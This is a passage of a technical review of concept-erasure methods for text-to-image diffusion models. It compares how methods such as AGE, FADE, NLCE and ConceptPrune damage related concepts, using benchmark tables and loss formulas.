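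They repeated this for every concept in the set and treated the results as a graph, in which the link from $e$ to $c$ has the weight $\Delta(e,c)$. Most of the strong links stay within a group, so erasing a concept mostly damages others in its group. Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, found a similar pattern. They asked language models to rank the neighbours of "Formula 1 car" by similarity, erased the car, and measured how much the pictures of each neighbour changed. The more similar neighbours tended to change more, though the estimates are rough because they used only 30 pictures per concept from each model. The cause may be overlap between the activations of related concepts, which Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measure with an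 overlap coefficient.

Locality seems to conflict with Gandikota and colleagues' finding that erasing French horns badly damaged chain saws and fish. But they counted only the classifier's first guess, and they used ESD-u, which changes most of the network. Bui and colleagues also found weak damage to distant concepts when they used stricter scores, so locality holds only for strong effects.

The graph is also asymmetric: erasing $e$ can hurt $c$ more than erasing $c$ hurts $e$. Even a single matrix behaves this way. If an edit adds the smallest matrix that shifts the output for $e$ by $\delta_e$, and nothing is on the retain list, the output for $c$ shifts by

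$$\frac{e\cdot c}{\|e\|^2}\,\delta_e$$

The product $e\cdot c$ is the same whichever concept is erased, but the two vectors usually differ in length and in the shift needed to erase them.

Whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased, the model got worse at drawing bell cotes and oboes. The unedited model already drew them poorly, with detection scores of roughly 60 to 80 percent, where most other concepts scored close to 100. One failed oboe picture shows a man and no oboe. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same pattern, but with the bell cote and the projector. The way the score works may explain part of this. When a model draws a concept poorly, many of its pictures only just pass the five-guess test, so a small loss of quality makes them fail. The same loss goes unnoticed in concepts the model draws well, because most of those pictures pass comfortably. If so, the damage to the oboe suggests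 that other concepts also got slightly worse.

Erasing "nudity", "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh" or "gun" hardly affected NetFive apart from the fragile concepts. This is weak evidence that erasing nudity is safe, because NetFive contains no people, and pictures of people got worse in the 2024 experiments by Bui and colleagues. In those experiments, erasing garbage trucks harmed boats, cars and buses but hardly affected pictures of women. NetFive also tests one object at a time, so it can't detect the losses in counting and colour that Komaei Koma and colleagues found.

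### Seven replacements for the same concept

In a second experiment, Bui and colleagues took one concept from each group and erased it seven times, each time with a different replacement: a synonym, two close relatives, the general category, two unrelated concepts, and an empty prompt.

The synonym did the least damage to neighbours but was also the worst at erasing the target. The unrelated concepts and the empty prompt did the most damage, in roughly equal amounts. Apart from the synonym, close relatives preserved the neighbours best in all five groups, for example when the model learned to draw a Clumber spaniel for "English springer" or a moving van for "garbage truck".

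The one-matrix example explains most of this. The shift $\delta$ is the difference between the outputs for the replacement and the target, and each neighbour's output shifts by a fraction of $\delta$. A replacement closer to the target makes $\delta$ smaller, so the neighbours move less. If the replacement is a synonym of the target, $\delta$ is close to zero and the edit erases almost nothing.

Replacing "English springer" with the general category "dog" still damaged the other breeds in the experiment, even though Bui and colleagues use this example to introduce the idea. General categories also erased the target concept slightly less. Perhaps a model that learns to draw an unspecific dog for "springer" loses some of the detail that distinguishes breeds, but nobody has tested this.

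In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten targets, including corgis, knives and the Eiffel Tower. They changed only the replacement. The percentages below are average falls in a concept's score relative to the original model.

| Replacement | Examples for "corgi" | Target | Close neighbours | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | Welsh corgi | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
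| Similar in appearance | dachshund, shiba inu | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| General or empty | dog, empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Sibling | poodle, beagle | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Unrelated | banana, airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

A sibling is a concept from the same category that lacks the target's defining features. Close neighbours lose six to ten times as much as random concepts, which supports locality. The table also confirms that near-synonyms barely erase the target and that unrelated replacements do the most harm, but unrelated replacements also erase far more. Per point of erasure, neighbours lose 0.15 points when the replacement is a sibling, 0.18 when it is an unrelated concept and 0.20 when it is a general or empty one. Siblings still do the least harm by this measure, but their advantage is much smaller than in the neighbour column alone.

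How well a replacement works also depends on the erasure method. With a closed-form method called SPEED, Zhang and colleagues still detected a dog in 97.5 percent of pictures when the replacement was an empty prompt, but in 3 percent when it was "cat". The "cat" version also had a better retain list, with wolves and other animals instead of random objects, which may explain part of the difference. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports only small differences between replacements. When its method erased single classes from a set of ten, accuracy on the rest was 97.9 percent with an empty prompt, 98.3 percent with a random replacement and 98.7 percent with a chosen one. When it erased 100 celebrities, replacing them with "car" preserved other celebrities better than an empty prompt did (94.7 against 91.6 percent).

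Replacing nudity with a more specific concept can suppress it better but do more damage to harmless images. Zhang and colleagues tried phrases such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" in place of "a person wearing clothes". With SPEED, this cut NudeNet detections from 75 to 15 but raised FID on ordinary captions from 25.8 to 31.6. With MACE, detections fell from 80 to 33 and FID rose from 9.2 to 14.3. The gardener phrase still describes a person, but it is further from most pictures of people than "a person wearing clothes" is.

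Many developers of newer methods still choose general replacements by hand. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses "dressed person" for nudity and "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), a method for flow-matching models, replaces the target with a broader category, or with a clearly different member of the same category if no broader one is obvious. Bui and colleagues' results suggest the opposite order. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the replacement as the combination of several safe concepts closest to the target, since a closer replacement generally requires a smaller change to the weights.

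### Adaptive Guided Erasure

Choosing a close relative by hand becomes impractical with many targets, so Bui and colleagues automated the choice in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{e}\;\max_{r\in C}\Big[\underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta}(e)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\|_2^2}_{L_1}+\lambda\underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta}(r)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\|_2^2}_{L_2}\Big]$$

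where $e$ is a target, $r$ is its replacement, $C$ is a vocabulary of candidates, and $\theta^*$ are the original weights. The outer minimisation trains the model as usual. $L_1$ makes it respond to the target as the original model responded to the replacement, and $L_2$ keeps its response to the replacement itself unchanged.

The inner maximisation selects the replacement. A synonym gives a small $L_1$ because the model already treats it like the target, so a large $L_1$ rules out synonyms. $L_2$ is largest for the concept that the edit has disturbed most. Since damage is local, this concept should be closely related to the target.

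Trying every candidate at every step would take too long, so AGE learns a mixture of them. Each candidate has a weight. A function called Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to the weights and sharpens them until a few dominate, and the replacement's text vector is the weighted sum of the candidates' vectors. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a target and retrieves the weights it last used for that target. At the start, all candidates have equal weight.
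2. It adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the total loss.
3. It adjusts the model slightly in the direction that reduces the loss for this mixture.

Mixing two vectors doesn't always produce a blended image. When Bui and colleagues moved gradually from the vector for "English springer" to the one for "Border collie", the picture flipped from one breed to the other about halfway.

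$L_1$ alone would favour the most distant concept available. $L_2$ helps keep the replacement close to the target, and AGE also limits the candidates to the 100 whose text vectors are closest to the target's. Even so, with ImageNet classes as the vocabulary, the choices started close to the target and drifted towards less related concepts during training. With a list of similar objects suggested by ChatGPT, the method instead replaced "church" with "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and the churches never fully disappeared.

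### Protecting the most sensitive concept

AGE grew out of a method that the same group published in 2024, adversarial preservation. It too searches for a concept during training, but uses it only for the retain term:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{a\in R}\;\mathbb{E}_{e}\Big[\|\epsilon_{\theta}(e)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(n)\|_2^2+\lambda\|\epsilon_{\theta}(a)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The replacement $n$ is always a neutral prompt. The program looks for the concept $a$ whose output the edit has changed most and protects that concept in the next training step. AGE uses a single concept in place of both $n$ and $a$.

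A simpler experiment by Bui and colleagues motivated the method. When they erased garbage trucks, preserving "road" protected other concepts better than preserving an empty prompt, and preserving the most sensitive concept worked better still. Likewise, preserving "person" helped when they erased nudity.

The most sensitive concept is hard to find. Closeness in the text encoder is a poor guide to damage, although both methods use it to narrow down the candidates. In one test, the empty prompt had the closest text vector to "nudity" apart from "naked", yet its pictures were damaged the least. The search can also settle on odd words. For garbage trucks, it moved from "truck" to "title", "morning" and finally "great", although the pictures that the partly edited model produced for these words changed smoothly.

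Increasing the search from two to eight steps per training step lowered the share of preserved objects that the classifier recognised from 83 to 71 percent. If the method works by protecting whatever erasure damages most, a more thorough search should help, and the 2024 paper doesn't explain why it made the results worse.

### Is preservation near-perfect?

Bui and colleagues claim that AGE achieves "near-perfect preservation" of harmless concepts. Their main evidence comes from the ten object classes that Gandikota and colleagues used earlier. In each of four runs, every method erased five classes at once and had to preserve the other five. The erasure column shows how often the erased class was missing from the classifier's five best guesses.

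| Method | Targets erased | Others recognised, first guess | Others recognised, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4% | 78.0% | 97.6% |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% | 49.5% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 41.2% | 56.1% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 47.4% | 72.8% |
| Adversarial preservation | 96.1% | 55.2% | 79.9% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 73.6% | 95.6% |

AGE comes within two points of the original model on the five-guess score and within five on the first guess, which is impressive compared with the other methods. But the preserved classes, such as golf balls and tench (a fish), are mostly not closely related to the erased ones. The heavy losses of UCE and ESD show that damage spreads well beyond closely related concepts when a method erases several concepts together.

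Much of AGE's lead may come from its vocabulary. In these tests it chose replacements from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which also supply the test objects, while adversarial preservation used 3,000 common English words. Bui and colleagues also tried AGE with other vocabularies on one set of five targets, and the 2024 paper has a similar test. With the common English words, AGE preserved 85.4 percent of the other objects and adversarial preservation 83.0 percent. With CLIP's vocabulary, the figures were 87.6 and 87.2 percent. Adversarial preservation erased about 95 percent of targets in both cases, while AGE erased 88 percent with the common English words and 85 percent with CLIP's vocabulary. If both papers used the same five targets, which they don't state, choosing a better replacement adds little once the vocabulary is the same.

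On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AGE preserved 83.4 percent of the other objects, well above ESD's 75.5 percent but far below the original model's 98.2 percent.

AGE also fails more often than most other erasure methods when a prompt uses a synonym, such as "trash truck" after "garbage truck" has been erased. Across such synonyms, the classifier still found the erased object in 37.7 percent of AGE's pictures, compared with 18.4 percent for ESD and 15.3 percent for MACE. A replacement close to the target seems to leave more related concepts intact, including the target's synonyms.

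The results for artistic styles are mixed. Bui and colleagues erased one of five artists at a time and used LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, to compare pictures in the other four styles with the original model's. AGE's pictures differed by 0.44, a substantial change to styles the method was supposed to leave alone. UCE's differed by 0.40 and MACE's by 0.25, although MACE did much less to remove the erased artist.

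In the nudity test, NudeNet flagged 1.5 percent of AGE's images for the I2P prompts and 1.7 percent of those from adversarial preservation. At a more sensitive setting, the detector flagged more of AGE's images (5.1 percent against 3.6). AGE had the better FID on ordinary captions (14.2 against 15.5). During training, it selected words such as "model", "drawing" and "toy" as replacements. Bui and colleagues didn't check whether the edited model can still draw clothed people, and a good FID doesn't show that it can.

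The experiment that came closest to testing close relatives of the erased breed involved erasing all 25 NetFive concepts at once and measuring 75 others, 25 of which resembled the targets. With ImageNet as the vocabulary, the average preservation score was 91.8 percent for AGE, compared with 96.8 percent for the original model and 72.1 percent for ESD. Some similar concepts lost more than the average. The score for instruments such as guitars and cellos fell from 98.8 to 80.4 percent, and the score for devices such as laptops and televisions fell from 92.0 to 69.6 percent. The similar animals kept 99.8 percent, but they were Chihuahuas, Tibetan mastiffs, foxes, wolves and hyenas, and included no spaniels or setters.

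AGE also erased less than ESD in this test. The classifier still found the target in 34 percent of AGE's pictures, compared with 22 percent of ESD's. When Bui and colleagues switched to common English words, AGE erased about as much as ESD, but its preservation dropped to 73.9 percent, barely above ESD's. They report no test of how well the model draws a Clumber spaniel after AGE erases only the English springer.

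## Tests on the closest relatives of an erased concept

Several studies since 2025 have tested how erasing a concept affects its closest relatives, mostly in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) use golf balls as an example in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*. When ESD or SPM erases golf balls, the model also gets worse at drawing tennis balls, baseballs and other balls.

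### How FADE chooses and protects neighbours

Their own method, FADE, selects a target's neighbours from the classes of a dataset, such as the 120 breeds in Stanford Dogs. The unedited model generates several pictures of every class, CLIP turns each picture into a vector, and the program averages the vectors for each class. The neighbours are the five classes whose averages have the highest cosine similarity to the target's. For the Welsh springer spaniel, these are the Brittany spaniel (0.98), English springer (0.97), English setter, cocker spaniel and Sussex spaniel.

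FADE then trains small matrices that it adds to the frozen original weights. The loss has three terms. With $e$ for the target, $A$ for pictures of the neighbours and $D$ for pictures of the target, the first is

$$L_{er}=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\|\epsilon_\theta(e)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x)\|_2^2-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\|\epsilon_\theta(e)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x)\|_2^2+\delta\Big)$$

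The first average is the distance between the edited model's response to the target and the original model's response to the neighbours. The second is the distance between that same edited response and the original model's response to the target. The loss reaches zero once the second distance exceeds the first by the margin $\delta$, so training moves the edited response away from the original one and towards the neighbours, which in effect serve as a replacement concept. Thakral and colleagues describe the margin as keeping the target apart from its neighbours, but the formula brings them closer together.

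The guidance term, $L_{guid}=\|\epsilon_\theta(e)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\varnothing)\|_2^2$, pulls the target towards a neutral "null" concept, much as ESD does with $\eta=0$. The adjacency term is the usual retain term applied to the neighbours. The default weights are 3 for erasing, 50 for guidance and 1,000 for adjacency.

When the target was the Welsh springer spaniel, removing the adjacency term lowered the neighbours' accuracy from 92.6 to 80.2 percent, as expected, but it also lowered erasure from 99.6 to 25.4 percent. The paper doesn't explain why erasure got worse, when removing a constraint should have made the target easier to erase.

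Thakral and colleagues erased three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds, one at a time, and used a classifier to check the five neighbours of each. They also asked 40 people to judge pictures of each target and its three closest neighbours. The table gives averages over the nine targets. Kumari and colleagues developed Concept Ablation. Receler adds small layers after cross-attention and trains them against adversarial prompts.

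| Method | Target erased (classifier) | Neighbours recognised (classifier) | Target erased (people) | Neighbours recognised (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADE | 99.9% | 93.3% | 51.9% | 69.6% |
| SPM | 69.7% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 61.7% |
| Concept Ablation | 62.6% | 68.9% | 30.1% | 53.1% |
| UCE | 99.4% | 44.8% | – | – |
| ESD | 100% | 21.4% | 73.3% | 37.2% |
| Receler | 100% | 1.8% | 86.7% | 0.03% |

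FADE preserves neighbours best by either measure. But people thought it had removed the target in only about half the pictures, compared with almost 100 percent according to the classifier. The participants saw real examples first, but they may still have found the breeds hard to tell apart, especially if FADE turns a Welsh springer into something like a Brittany. A classifier trained on these breeds can detect a change that most people wouldn't notice.

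The paper's supplement gives the results for each neighbour. After ESD erased the Welsh springer, the classifier recognised no Brittanys, English springers or English setters, but it still recognised 40 percent of cocker spaniels and 61 percent of Sussex spaniels. Nearly all of ESD's scores are multiples of ten, so they probably come from a few pictures per breed. With FADE, accuracy for the Brittany fell from 95.4 to 81.9 percent, while the other four breeds stayed within about a point of their original scores. Accuracy for the Pekinese fell by a similar amount when FADE erased the Pomeranian. In both cases, accuracy fell most for the closest neighbour, even though FADE had trained on it.

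Some failures relate more to a flower's name than to its appearance. After ESD or Receler erased the blanket flower, the prompt "Sweet William flower" produced an image of a man, and "Black-eyed Susan flower" produced an image of a girl with a black eye.

The supplement also complicates the earlier finding that close relatives make the best replacements. When Thakral and colleagues used Concept Ablation to replace the Welsh springer with "English springer" instead of "dog", the neighbours' accuracy fell from 66.7 to 61.4 percent. Judging by their combined score, erasure improved from 63 to about 80 percent, so the two edits differed in strength as well as in replacement.

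### EraseBench

A neighbour doesn't have to look like the target. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench with more than 100 concepts and four kinds of relation:

- Similar appearance: erase "cat", then test tigers, cheetahs, lynxes and panthers.
- Similar artistic style: erase Van Gogh, then test Cézanne and Émile Bernard.
- Subset and superset: erase "goldfish", then test guppies and clownfish. (The name is misleading, since neither kind of fish includes the other.)
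- Common pairs: erase "sun", then test "moon".

The benchmark also covers paraphrases of the target, such as "kitten" and "tabby" for "cat", which should be erased too. Many of the related concepts came from language models, and people removed those that image generators couldn't draw well. Each concept has more than ten prompts, with ten pictures for each prompt.

The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept. The first two columns come from the test on similar appearance.

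| Method | Target | Paraphrases | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

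UCE, which preserves the most, also erases the least. Erasing "lock" reduced the share of recognisable keys from 98 percent to 59 percent with ESD and to 30 percent with Receler. Such losses among paired objects are surprising because a key looks nothing like a lock. A method like FADE, which chooses neighbours by comparing pictures, would probably leave out keys.

Results varied widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. After erasing "cat", Receler produced a recognisable tiger in 27 percent of pictures and AdvUnlearn in 99 percent. UCE usually preserves neighbouring concepts best, but erasing "goat" with it reduced recognisable sheep from 99 to 37 percent. Houses and hot-air balloons stayed recognisable in 100 percent of pictures under every method. CLIP's classifications aren't always reliable. It recognised seals in 53 percent of the original model's pictures and in 74 percent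 after UCE had supposedly erased them, perhaps because the word "seal" has other meanings.

Recognisable pictures can still have visible flaws. Amara and colleagues scored these flaws with a model trained on human ratings, where higher scores mean fewer flaws. Erasing "cat" lowered the score for related animals from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn, so UCE no longer had an advantage. Eleven people also compared UCE's pictures with the original model's, and tended to find the original model's better and less distorted.

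### Red cars and red buses

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests how erasure spreads through categories and descriptions. Its benchmark, Side Effect Evaluation, combines 79 everyday objects in 11 superclasses, such as vehicles and furniture, with sizes, colours and materials. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. Erasing "car" should remove red cars but leave red buses.

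In the original model's pictures, CLIP recognised 92 percent of the concepts that erasure should leave intact. After erasure, this fell to 67 percent with UCE and to between 53 and 58 percent with RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn. The losses were largest for concepts close to the target. In one example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the six methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were similar. The losses are much larger than EraseBench found for houses and balloons, possibly because most of the prompts in this test also ask for particular attributes.

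The methods also rank differently here than in Thakral and colleagues' results. In that study, SPM kept far more neighbours than UCE among dogs, flowers and birds, but here UCE comes first and SPM last. A developer who relied on either study alone could easily pick the wrong method for another kind of target.

Erasing a superclass, the general word for a category, had little effect on the category's members, although erasing a specific concept can damage its siblings. After UCE erased "vehicle", 94 percent of pictures from prompts for particular vehicles still showed a vehicle, compared with 96 percent before. For eight of the 11 superclasses, the figure stayed at roughly 80 percent or more under every method.

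Saha and colleagues also measured attribute leakage, in which a word describing the target changes another object instead. Their prompts named both, such as "a wooden bench and a bird". When a method erases the bench, the picture may show a wooden bird. The unedited model already misplaced attributes in 35 percent of pictures, and erasure raised this to between 52 percent (UCE) and 61 percent (SPM). In the bench example, the cross-attention for "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird.

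In the attention maps for the target's own name, Saha and colleagues found that attention stayed concentrated when erasure succeeded and scattered over irrelevant areas when the target still appeared. This is the opposite of an unedited model, where attention for a word concentrates on the object if it appears and spreads across the picture if it doesn't. Across six methods, those that left more of the target also had more scattered attention, but this correlation doesn't show whether scattered attention causes the failures.

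They then tried to make the erasure more complete by also erasing a concept's 63 variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing them one after another removed the target more thoroughly than erasing them all at once. However, the comparison measures only what remains of the target, and dozens of edits in a row could badly damage closely related concepts.

### Confining the edit to part of the picture

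If the damage comes from editing too much, one remedy is to edit only the part of the picture that contains the target, as the 2025 method GLoCE does with an adapter that switches on only where it detects the target. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that this doesn't protect closely related concepts. When GLoCE was used to erase camellias, a classifier still recognised 92 percent of the camellias but only 79 percent of the other flowers.

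GLoCE did much better when it had to erase one of two celebrities in a picture. It kept the other recognisable in about 95 percent of cases, compared with 65 to 78 percent for MACE. Confining the edit to the region that looks most like the target protects a person elsewhere in the picture. It probably can't protect a beagle when the target is another hound, because the beagle is the region that looks most like the target.

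Shi and colleagues' own method, NLCE, needs no training and works in three stages:

1. It weakens the target's directions in the text vectors and restores part of what the neighbours lose. It does this by changing $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers.
2. At each denoising step, it runs the network once to find where the words that still carry the target's meaning attract attention. It then runs the network again with less attention to those words in those places.
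3. Where the signal from the second stage exceeds a threshold, it sets the activations to zero.

In the first stage, the program represents the target by a few main directions and builds a matrix $P_F$ that extracts the part of a vector lying along them. It gives the most important directions the most weight. A second matrix, $P_N$, does the same for the neighbours. The operation on a text vector $x$ is then

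$$P_c\,x = x-\beta P_F x+\gamma P_N P_F x$$

The middle term removes the part of a vector that lies along the target's direction. The last term adds back whatever in that part also lies along the neighbours' directions. Suppose there is one neighbour, whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target's, and $\beta=\gamma=1$. Removing the target's direction alone would leave the neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 to its original vector. Adding the last term raises this to 0.9, so the repair is partial. The target becomes a weaker copy of the neighbour, so the neighbour again serves as the replacement.

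The next table averages results for two flowers and two dog breeds, which each method erased one at a time. The last column covers all the other flowers or breeds in the test, including distant ones.

| Method | Target still recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| NLCE | 7.0% | 80.3% |
| GLoCE | 59.0% | 76.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 6.0% | 69.1% |
| RECE | 0% | 67.5% |
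| SPM | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| ESD-x | 12.0% | 62.4% |
| UCE | 9.0% | 56.4% |
| MACE | 2.0% | 50.3% |

NLCE preserves only four points more than GLoCE. Its main advantage is that it actually removes the target, but it still loses a fifth of the other classes. Some of that loss may come from the test itself. The original model's perfect scores suggest that Shi and colleagues kept only examples that the classifier recognised. If so, any change to a picture can only lower the score.

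NLCE preserved other breeds better when it erased ten dog breeds at once (91.9 percent retention) than when it erased either breed alone (79.1 and 75.9 percent). This is probably because, with several targets, the method applies each edit only if the prompt names that edit's target or something close to it. Prompts for most other breeds may therefore run on the original model. Changing the neighbour weight $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 1.2 left retention at 91.9 percent, so the neighbour term doesn't seem to protect the other breeds in this setting.

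The doubt about FADE's erased flowers also applies to NLCE's. Its pictures for "Alpine sea holly" still look much like the original flower, although the classifier labels them as Mexican aster, clematis or oxeye daisy.

### Neighbours outside the list

FADE and NLCE both protect a list of neighbours, so their good scores might mean only that the model can still generate the listed concepts. Thakral and colleagues tested this for FADE by extending the evaluation to the 100 classes closest to each target, 95 of which FADE had not used in training. Accuracy stayed above 75 percent throughout. This is encouraging, but those 95 classes were all less similar to the target than the five on the list. A harder test would be to leave the Brittany off the list, train on the more distant spaniels, and check whether the model can still generate a Brittany.

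Shi and colleagues' evaluation is tougher in this respect because it covers all remaining classes, most of which aren't on NLCE's lists. NLCE builds each list by taking the Wikipedia titles closest in meaning to the target, dropping abstract or obscure ones, and ranking the rest by how similar their pictures look. This produces some strange neighbours. The ten for the Alpine sea holly include Mount Sunflower, a hill in Kansas, and those for the bluetick hound include the cartoon dog Huckleberry Hound. For the breed "Chow", the list included a restaurant chain called Chi-Chi's and the business executive Shou Zi Chew, and the erasure failed. Specifying "Chow (Dog Breed)" produced a list of real dogs.

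*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) separates protected concepts from tested ones more cleanly. It protects 40 of the 80 harmless COCO concepts during erasure and tests the other 40, whose CLIP scores hardly change. But the tested concepts are ordinary objects rather than close relatives of the target, and CLIP scores have missed serious damage in other studies.

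A longer list of concepts to preserve, called the retain set, isn't necessarily better. Amara and colleagues added tigers, panthers and other relatives to the retain set one by one while erasing "cat". Images of the relatives improved but remained worse than before erasure, and cats gradually reappeared. Adding unrelated concepts such as houses and boats didn't prevent the flaws. The evidence consists of sample pictures. In a separate test, erasing a concept together with its paraphrases raised the quality score for similar objects from 71.9 to 78.3, so defining the target better may help as much as lengthening the retain set. Bui and colleagues likewise got their best compromise on NetFive from a hand-made vocabulary of related words.

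Some newer methods don't need a list of concepts to preserve. *TILDE* (2026) reports nearly complete erasure and good preservation without one, but related objects remain harder to preserve than related characters or styles. Adding prompts to retain still helped when erasing the cartoon character Pikachu. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) compares its method with AdaVD, an older method that edits value vectors. When the newer method erased Snoopy, pictures of Mickey Mouse changed less (an FID of 4.43 against 5.72). When it erased Snoopy and Mickey together, it preserved SpongeBob better than AdaVD did but removed less of Mickey.

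*RASteer* (2026) edits activations while the model runs. It removes from the erasure direction whatever that direction shares with the concepts on a retain list. According to the paper, concepts poorly represented on the list may still be damaged, and when the target overlaps heavily with the protected concepts, little of the direction remains for erasing the target.

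## Zeroing the weights most active for a concept

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) makes a much smaller edit than ESD, which trains most of the network, or UCE, which rewrites matrices that every prompt passes through. It sets about 0.12 percent of the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4, to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The method has no retain set, so to avoid damaging other images it relies on finding weights that serve the target concept and little else.

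### How ConceptPrune selects weights

ConceptPrune changes only the second matrix, $W$, in each feed-forward layer. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 such layers. $W$ takes the neurons' values as input, and the weight $W_{ij}$ sets how strongly neuron $j$ affects output $i$.

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the target. For Van Gogh, they pair "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" with "a cat". For parachutes, they pair "a parachute in a garden" with "a garden". The prompts without the target are the reference prompts.
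2. The model denoises with both prompts of a pair, starting from the same noise, and the program records the neurons' activations.
3. At each denoising step, the program scores every weight, once for the target prompts and once for the reference prompts:
$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|h_j\|_2$$
Here $h_j$ lists the activations of neuron $j$ over all the prompts and positions. A weight scores high if it is large and its neuron is active.
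4. In each row of the matrix, the program marks the top $k$ percent of weights by target score, with $k=1$ for nudity and $k=2$ for objects and styles.
5. It removes the mark from any weight that scores at least as high on the reference prompts.
6. It joins the marks from roughly the first ten of 50 steps and permanently sets every marked weight to zero.

Because of the last step in ConceptPrune's procedure, a weight that qualifies at a single denoising step is removed for every denoising step and every prompt. The score comes from Wanda, a method for compressing language models. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores, which the model needs least, whereas ConceptPrune removes some of those with the highest.

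### What the edit removed

According to Chavhan and colleagues, the number of I2P prompts that produced nudity fell from 796 to 47 out of 4,703. The figure of 796 matches Gandikota and colleagues' count of exposed body parts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it may be a count of body parts rather than prompts. In *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later found a similar drop, from 665 exposed body parts with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 33 after ConceptPrune.

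Ordinary pictures got somewhat worse when Chavhan and colleagues erased five artists' styles, one at a time. The average FID on COCO captions rose from 14.5 to 16.9, and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 29.9. UCE erased the styles less thoroughly but kept the CLIP score at 31.3. COCO averages hardly move when a model loses a single rare concept, so a 1.4-point drop suggests slightly worse pictures for a great many captions.

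The results for objects are disputed. Chavhan and colleagues used ConceptPrune to erase ten ImageNet classes, one at a time, and report that a classifier still recognised the other nine in 80.4 percent of pictures on average, against 66.9 percent for ESD. For two of the targets, the figure is above 93 percent. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored only about 78 percent in Gandikota and colleagues' version of this test, and deleting weights is unlikely to have raised accuracy that much. Sun and colleagues repeated the test for four targets and found that the other classes kept only 65 to 73 percent of their original accuracy after ConceptPrune.

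None of these tests includes a close relative of the target. Chavhan and colleagues list as a limitation that erasing the English springer also removed "a few related dog breeds", but they don't name the breeds or give figures. The ten classes contain no other dog, so the paper's accuracy table couldn't have shown the loss.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, measured how erasing one artist's style affects related styles. They used ConceptPrune to erase Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then requested pictures in the styles of five other artists, including Monet and Munch. A classifier's ten best guesses left out the requested style for 39.2 percent of the pictures, compared with 6.2 percent before the edit. Five everyday objects were almost unaffected (0.9 percent missing, compared with 0.7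 percent before). ESD did about as much harm to the other artists' styles (37.0 percent missing), but it removed Van Gogh's style from 90 percent of pictures, compared with 74.5 percent for ConceptPrune.

### A weight that two breeds share

The comparison in step 5 protects only what the reference prompts describe. For the English springer, these prompts describe gardens, beaches and rooms without a dog. A weight that helps draw every spaniel is far more active for "an English springer in a garden" than for "a garden", so it looks specific to springers.

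An invented example with three weights from one row of the matrix shows the effect. The last three columns give the activation of each weight's neuron. ConceptPrune never runs the Clumber spaniel prompts.

| What the neuron responds to | Weight | Springer prompts | Reference prompts | Clumber spaniel prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ears and wavy coat | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| The springer's markings | 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
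| Grass | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The weights score 4.0, 1.8 and 3.0 on the springer prompts. Suppose the program marks the top two, the coat weight and the grass weight. The grass weight scores 3.6 on the reference prompts, so the program unmarks it. The coat weight scores only 0.5 there, so it stays marked and the program sets it to zero.

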